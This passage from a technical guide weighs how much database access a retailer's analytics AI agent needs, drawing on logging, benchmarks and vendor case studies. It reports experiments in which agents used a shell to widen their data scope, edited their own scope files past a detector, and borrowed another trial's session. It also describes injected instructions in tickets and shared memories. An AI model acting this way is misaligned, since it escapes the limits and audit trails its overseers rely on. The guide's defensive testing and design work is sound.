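The bound applies only to the model, instructions and prompts in the test. A new version of the model resets $n$ to zero. Baig and colleagues point out that passing $n$ trials limits the likely failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

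Trials in which something other than the model's resistance made a leak unlikely can make the model look safer than it is. In one experiment, 46 of 132 obvious attacks succeeded when the tool let the model choose a hotel and had no added safeguard. The same attacks never succeeded in 108 trials with a safeguard. Pooling the two groups would lower the leak rate from 35% to 19%, although no model had become better at resisting the attacks.

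Hostile prompts are more useful for finding arrows missing from the drawing. The team can tell a capable agent in the test copy to find the planted secrets by any means. In the same experiment, the researchers gave some agents a shell without at first considering it important, and several used it to change which hotel they could read. A drawing made before the experiment would probably have left out the arrow for that route.

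### What to log

Even a careful check can miss a route, so the retailer needs a log that would show someone using it. For each tool call, the log should include the time, user, session, tool, arguments, decision and number of rows returned. It should leave out the returned rows and all credentials, and the agent should have no tool that can change the log.

The log also needs to list every table the query touched. Baig and colleagues originally recorded only the main table, so if a join had exposed guests' details, the log would not have shown the guest table. Their current log lists all the tables but not the filters. If the server applies its filter correctly but for the wrong hotel, and the user is allowed to see that hotel, the entry looks normal. Recording the scope the server applied would reveal the mistake.

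The researchers' first detector looked for calls that used an unfamiliar scope file, and it found five of the 12 agents that had changed their own scope. The other seven had edited the file they already had, so its location looked normal. The researchers found all 12 only when they compared the scope in force at each call with the one they had issued.

A log can also attribute calls to the wrong user. Some agents in the experiment used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the server recorded their calls under that trial because it took the trial's name from the file. One Claude agent that had leaked nothing appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction, because another agent had used its session. The researchers noticed the error because the calls came at the wrong time.

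The same thing would happen at the retailer if someone stole the northern manager's token. A log that identifies users only by their tokens would attribute all the thief's queries to the manager. The server should also record facts that the token does not supply, such as the network address, the container that sent the call and the host's identifier for the question. If the manager's token arrives from an unfamiliar container, or with no matching question, an investigator has reason to doubt that the manager sent the call.

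### Measuring the cost to users

The team also has to measure wrongful refusals, which are legitimate requests that the controls block. It can collect 200 real questions that the agent is supposed to answer, run them, and count how many are blocked. If none are, the same $3/n$ rule implies that the true rate is probably below 1.5% for questions like those.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their access control system, SEAgent, with an earlier one, IsolateGPT. On tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions and completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent and stopped every attack in the benchmarks. These are the developers' own results on published sets of attacks, so a company with different tools should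 repeat the measurement.

Some wrongful refusals come from handling small mistakes too strictly. In the hotel system, an administrator could easily put a user in the wrong level of a group list. The server then rejected the user's whole token, and this locked a real account out of hotels it was entitled to see. Baig and colleagues now log this mistake and otherwise ignore it, but they still reject tokens with malformed permissions. They argue that silently dropping a malformed permission would be worse, because the user would lose some access and staff would look for an ordinary software fault.

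Changes in traffic can distort measurements of delay. The same researchers first timed each type of database query in a separate block, and concluded that their new filter was faster than a plain list of hotels. When they alternated the queries, so that changes in traffic affected them equally, the plain list was faster. The retailer should alternate in the same way and time the whole question from request to answer. It should also report the slowest 5% as well as the median, because the median alone can hide a few managers who wait ten seconds every time.

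To measure the burden on users, the team can count the approvals, extra logins and region choices that each question requires. In the test copy, it can also occasionally include a request that users should reject. If most people approve it, the approval step takes time without adding much protection. A workaround, such as the API token the employee created to get past a blocked connection, is another warning sign because it can open a route that is missing from the graph.

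## What is lost when an agent cannot query the whole database?

The retailer's agent can report that revenue in the north fell by 15% last week, but it can't find out why. A popular product might have sold out, a delivery company might have stopped serving part of the region, or one wholesale customer might have left. The evidence is in `orders`, `customers` and `support_tickets`, but the agent can read only totals.

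### The case for broad access

Developers can write narrow tools only for questions they expect, and many business questions come up once and never again. In an account of how its staff analyse company data with Claude, Anthropic (2026) warns that restricted data environments often fail to cover these rare questions. Adding a metric or dashboard for each one produces clutter.

Investigations are even harder to plan for, because each result determines the next query. *The Data Agent Stack*, a newsletter series by The Agent Stack, describes how an agent at Meta investigated a fall in sign-ups. The agent queried the data, checked whether the logging had changed, and found a software release that had altered the format of the recorded events. An agent limited to a table of weekly sign-ups would have seen only the fall.

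Broad access also lets an agent check its answers. If the retailer's nightly job fails halfway through, `daily_sales` will show a drop in revenue that never happened. An agent that can count the rows in `orders` might notice the mistake, but one that can read only `daily_sales` has nothing to compare it with.

An agent that can query the whole database also gives faster answers. According to VentureBeat, a finance analyst at OpenAI used to spend hours finding datasets and writing queries to compare revenue across regions and customer groups, and now gets a chart in minutes. If the retailer's data team needs three days to add a summary table, a manager may have to reorder stock before the answer arrives. Long waits can also weaken security by encouraging workarounds, such as staff pasting their own database passwords into the conversation.

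These are good reasons to let an agent read more business data, but none of them applies to credentials. The difficult cases are personal data and free text.

### How OpenAI's data agents handle permissions

OpenAI's *Build a data agent* shows developers how to build an agent that answers questions such as why paid conversions dropped last week. The model has four tools, which find tables, search metric definitions and past queries, run SQL, and save corrections for later use. The application holds the database login and never gives it to the model. It also blocks statements that write data, stops slow queries and returns at most 100 rows.

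The guide treats the read-only database role as the security boundary, but a read-only role with broad grants could still expose the payment key. The key would easily fit within 100 rows. The guide suggests identifying each analyst at login and applying that person's permissions, but leaves this step to the developer.

Saved corrections can also carry text from one user to another, because the agent can share them with a whole team. If a malicious ticket led the agent to save an instruction, that instruction could enter a colleague's context the next day. The example instructs the model to save a memory only when the user explicitly asks, but an injection might override that instruction. The retailer could require the user to confirm each shared memory in a part of the interface that the model does not control.

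*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a much larger system for the company's staff. In January 2026, OpenAI's data platform had more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets. The agent explores the data, runs SQL and writes reports. If a query returns no rows, it looks for a faulty filter or join and tries again. In one example, a user asked why use of a product feature had dipped in December, and the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November.

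The agent has pass-through access, so users can query only tables they already have permission to read. If a user lacks access, the agent tells them or tries another dataset they are allowed to use. Because no separate agent role limits access further, an administrator's session at the retailer could still reach the payment key.

OpenAI's agent also reads Slack messages and documents and can search the web, so it may read text written by outsiders. The retrieval service enforces document permissions, but Xu and colleagues don't describe a defence against instructions planted in that text.

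The developers did find one advantage in restriction. They first gave the agent their full set of tools, but the overlap confused it, so they removed some and combined others. They were limiting tools rather than data, but the result shows that a smaller set of tools can improve reliability as well as security.

### Anthropic's account of its own analytics

Anthropic reports that Claude automates 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. If both figures describe the same mix of questions, about 90 in every 100 get a correct automated answer ($0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$) and about five get a wrong answer.

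The agent first looks for a suitable metric in a semantic layer. If it finds none, it reads reference documents about the relevant tables and writes its own SQL. Much of the guidance is in "skills", folders of written instructions on which source to use, which filters to apply and which mistakes to avoid. In the company's tests, accuracy never exceeded 21% without skills and was consistently above 95% overall with them.

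Anthropic also tested whether the agent would do better if it could search thousands of files of past SQL from dashboards, data pipelines and analysts' notebooks. It confirmed that the agent read the files before every answer, yet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but the agent failed to use them.

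The guidance needs constant maintenance because the data keeps changing. Before the team treated maintenance as an engineering task, accuracy on the tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month. The team now keeps the guidance with the code that builds the tables, and about 90% of changes to the data models include a change to a skill.

Anthropic reported these results about its own product and has not published the test questions. It acknowledges that such tests don't measure how the agent performs in real use, and that it has no robust way to catch plausible wrong answers that go unchallenged. The true accuracy could therefore be lower than 95%.

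The account also doesn't show whether broad access is necessary. The agent may fall back to raw tables, and Anthropic did not compare this setup with one limited to summaries. The search experiment doesn't show whether broad access is necessary either, because it added old queries rather than new tables. Anthropic believes that agents often perform much better with more context, but that broad data access conflicts with most companies' governance policies.

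### Dialpad's agent over fixed interfaces

Dialpad, a business communications company, took the opposite approach. *Beyond Text-to-SQL* (Singh, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never writes SQL and instead sends requests to the company's analytics interfaces, which work much like `get_metric` with more options. The model chooses an interface and fills in the fields, ordinary code works out the dates, and the system checks that the user is allowed to see each team or office in the request.

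Two software engineers and two data scientists spent 300 hours preparing 90 tasks with known answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96.67% of the requests ran, and two other language models judged an average of 77.22% of the answers correct. Roughly 17 tasks therefore ended in a wrong answer without an error. The model might, for example, have chosen the wrong team or time period. In production, Dialpad uses the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 71.67%.

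Singh and colleagues did not test a SQL-writing agent on the same tasks, so their result cannot show whether the fixed interfaces helped or hurt accuracy. It also doesn't show how many real questions the interfaces can answer. The experts wrote a correct request for every task, so the test included only questions the interfaces could handle.

### Comparisons on the same questions

The closest comparison comes from dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, asked 11 questions about an insurance company's data, 20 times each. The model either wrote SQL or chose from defined metrics and dimensions. The semantic layer covered eight questions. The other three needed joins that the layer could not express (dbt Labs, *Repeated runs on selected models*).

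| Method | Eight covered questions | Three uncovered questions | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer, either model | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |
| SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100.0% | 64.5% |

The semantic layer scored higher overall, but GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three questions the layer didn't cover correctly every time by writing SQL. A company that offered only the layer would have lost those answers. However, the layer returned an error when it couldn't answer, while SQL often produced a believable wrong number when it failed.

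A language model then added three tables and their definitions, combining data from existing tables. The layer could now answer all 11 questions, and scored 98.2% with Claude and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. SQL scores also rose, to 90.0% and 84.1% respectively.

Eleven questions is a small sample, and the model designed the new tables to answer those particular questions. The retailer wouldn't know next month's questions in advance. The SQL agent also received the whole database structure in its context, which Ganz and Perigaud say is impractical for larger databases.

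Another vendor disputes the need for a hand-built layer. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 from a system that profiles the database automatically. This suggests that good information about the data matters more than which layer supplies it. However, dbt had already published the questions, so a developer could have tuned a system to them.

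*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested access rules along with accuracy. The test used Claude Opus 4.8 and 100 questions about invented car dealerships, and 82 of the questions needed a query. It was then repeated with 40 questions about real vehicle-safety records. One version of the agent received only the database structure, another received metric definitions, and the third also received the user's access rule and had each query checked before it ran.

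| Version | Correct, invented data | Correct, real data | Broke the access rule, invented data | Broke the access rule, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0% | 65% | 78% | 33% |
| Definitions only | 50% | 68% | 35% | 33% |
| Definitions, access rule and checks | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first version had little chance of giving the expected answers, because nobody had told the model which filters the company's metrics require or which rows each user may see. Its score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model can't write SQL.

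The comparison also mixes two changes, because only the third version had both the access rule and the checks. The checks sent back only nine of the 82 queries, so the model usually followed the rule without correction once it was given the rule. The results do show that filtering rows need not reduce accuracy. But the checker inspects SQL that the model wrote, so a mistake in the checker could expose other rows unless the database enforces its own limit.

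A third experiment is sometimes relevant to arguments about access, though it tested guidance. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a four-kilobyte document explaining the data. Every model saw the full database structure in both cases. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, to about 68%. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer.

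Rumiantsau and Fokeev also describe an earlier test at the drug company Bayer, in which GPT-4 answered only 8.3% of questions correctly when given the full database structure. Showing it fewer tables reduced the failure rate to 50%, and supplying a document about the business instead raised accuracy to 78.3%. They emphasise the document, but the gain from showing fewer tables is also large, which suggests that access to more tables can make an agent less accurate if it has to work out which ones matter.

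In *SANA*, Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in large collections of tables and documents by replacing parts of an agent with idealised versions. Search was a major limitation in the larger of two collections, and data analysis was a limitation in both. An agent with permission to read everything can still fail to find the right table or misread it.

The retailer would most like to see a comparison that keeps the agent the same and changes only which tables its database login can read, but none of these experiments did that.

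### Current text-to-SQL scores

Public benchmarks for turning questions into SQL give a rough idea of what broad access can achieve. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% in June 2026 on BIRD, which uses 95 databases, according to Google figures reported in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. The human reference score in BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* is 92.96%.

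Spider 2.0-Snow uses larger business databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. At the end of May 2026, the top entry on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard scored 90.31%. The software around the model greatly affects the score. With Claude Sonnet 4, the benchmark's own simple agent scored 25.78%, while a specialised agent from the delivery company Meituan scored 61.43%.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in a smaller version of BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. A high score on these benchmarks may therefore partly reflect agreement with faulty reference answers. Neither benchmark measures how an agent performs with restricted access to tables, so the scores can't be compared with Dialpad's 77.22%.

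### An illustrative month

Suppose the retailer's managers ask 100 questions in a month. Coverage, $c$, is the share of questions that the available data can answer, and accuracy, $a$, is the share of those that the agent answers correctly. Out of $N$ questions,

$$\text{right} = Nca, \qquad \text{wrong} = Nc(1-a), \qquad \text{unanswered} = N(1-c).$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the agent becomes less accurate as it gets more tables to choose from, and that it declines any question its data cannot answer.

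| Access | Coverage | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary tables only | 60% | 95% | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Curated views | 80% | 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Full read access | 95% | 80% | 76 | 19 | 5 |

The summary tables give the highest accuracy, and full access gives the most right answers. But compared with the views, full access adds only four right answers and 11 wrong ones. To give no more wrong answers than the views, an agent with full access would need to be right about 92% of the time, since $1 - 8/95 \approx 0.92$.

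The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let $w$ be that harm relative to the value of a right answer, and ignore any harm from unanswered questions. Full access is better than the views only if $4 > 11w$, meaning $w$ is less than about a third. The summary tables are better than the views if $w$ is above 3. A manager exploring ideas for a promotion might accept full access, but finance staff preparing accounts should not.

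An agent with several levels of access could do better by using the narrowest source that covers each question. It would answer 60 questions from the summaries and get 57 right, then answer 20 more from the views and get 15 right. If it got nine of the remaining 15 right from the full database, the total would be 81 right and 14 wrong, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than if it used the full database for everything. Anthropic's agent follows a similar order and labels each answer with its source, so readers know which answers need checking.

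Withholding `integration_tokens` from the agent with full access would not change any of these numbers.

### Intermediate designs

The retailer can let the agent answer many of the unanswered questions without giving it access to the whole database. The table shows which designs make a secret unreachable and which only make its disclosure less likely.

| Design | Payment key in its own table | Password in a support ticket |
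|---|---|---|
| Summaries by default | Unreachable | Unreachable if the summaries contain no free text |
| Request path for new summaries | Unreachable if the job's role cannot read the key | Unreachable if no new summary copies free text |
| Masked copy for trained analysts | Unreachable if the job copies only listed tables and columns | Unreachable if the copy omits ticket text; less likely to leak if a filter cleans it |
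| Time-limited grant on chosen tables | Unreachable if the grant excludes its table | Less likely to leak if the grant includes ticket text |
| Time-limited grant on the whole database | Less likely to leak | Less likely to leak |
| SQL for the user to run | Outside the agent's context if its login cannot read the key | Outside the agent's context if its login cannot read the text |

When the agent can't answer a question, it records what is missing and can draft a query for a new summary using only table and column names. A developer then checks the draft for free text, secrets, small groups and totals that overlap with existing ones, and adds it to the nightly job. The agent must not be able to install any of the job's queries itself.

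For example, the team could add a table `lapsed_customers(month, region, customers)` that counts customers who have stopped ordering. If the manager also needs their names, the application can show them on an ordinary page, under the manager's own login and outside the agent's context.

A person should also decide what each new metric means. A language model wrote the three tables that worked well in dbt's test, but it wrote them for a known set of questions. When Anthropic had a model generate metric definitions from raw tables and query logs, the definitions looked plausible but produced worse test results than a smaller set written by people.

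Some investigations need individual records. For these, a nightly job can put a masked copy of `orders` and parts of `customers` on a separate server for a few trained analysts, leaving out names, addresses and free text. The job should replace each customer's number with a random one, using the same replacement in both tables so that analysts can still join them. A code calculated from the email address would be a poor replacement, because anyone who knew the address and the method could calculate the same code.

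The analysts' agent could then use `run_sql` on this copy without reaching the payment key. The copy would still contain personal data, since a detailed order history can identify someone even without their name. Training analysts helps them notice wrong answers but doesn't stop an agent from following a planted instruction.

If the analysts need the text of complaints, a filter can remove strings that look like credentials, but it will miss some passwords.

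**Time-limited grants.** An administrator could let an analyst's agent read `customers` for two hours to investigate a problem. PostgreSQL table grants don't expire, so a scheduled job has to revoke the grant. Setting an expiry date on the role's password is not enough, because sessions that are already open would continue.

A grant that lasts two hours a week is active about 1.2% of the time ($2/168$), but this figure overstates the protection because an instruction planted in a ticket can remain there until an agent with the right access reads it. Time-limited grants are therefore suitable for business records, but no grant to the agent should include the payment key.

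For restricted data, Anthropic's guidance tells the agent to return a SQL query for the user to run, instead of the results. The user runs it under their own login, and the results enter the model's context only if the user pastes them in. A written instruction only makes disclosure less likely, but the retailer could enforce this one by giving the agent's login no access to the restricted tables. The user still needs to read the query before running it, because a misled agent could write one that changes data or saves a secret where others can read it. A read-only login for these queries would prevent both.
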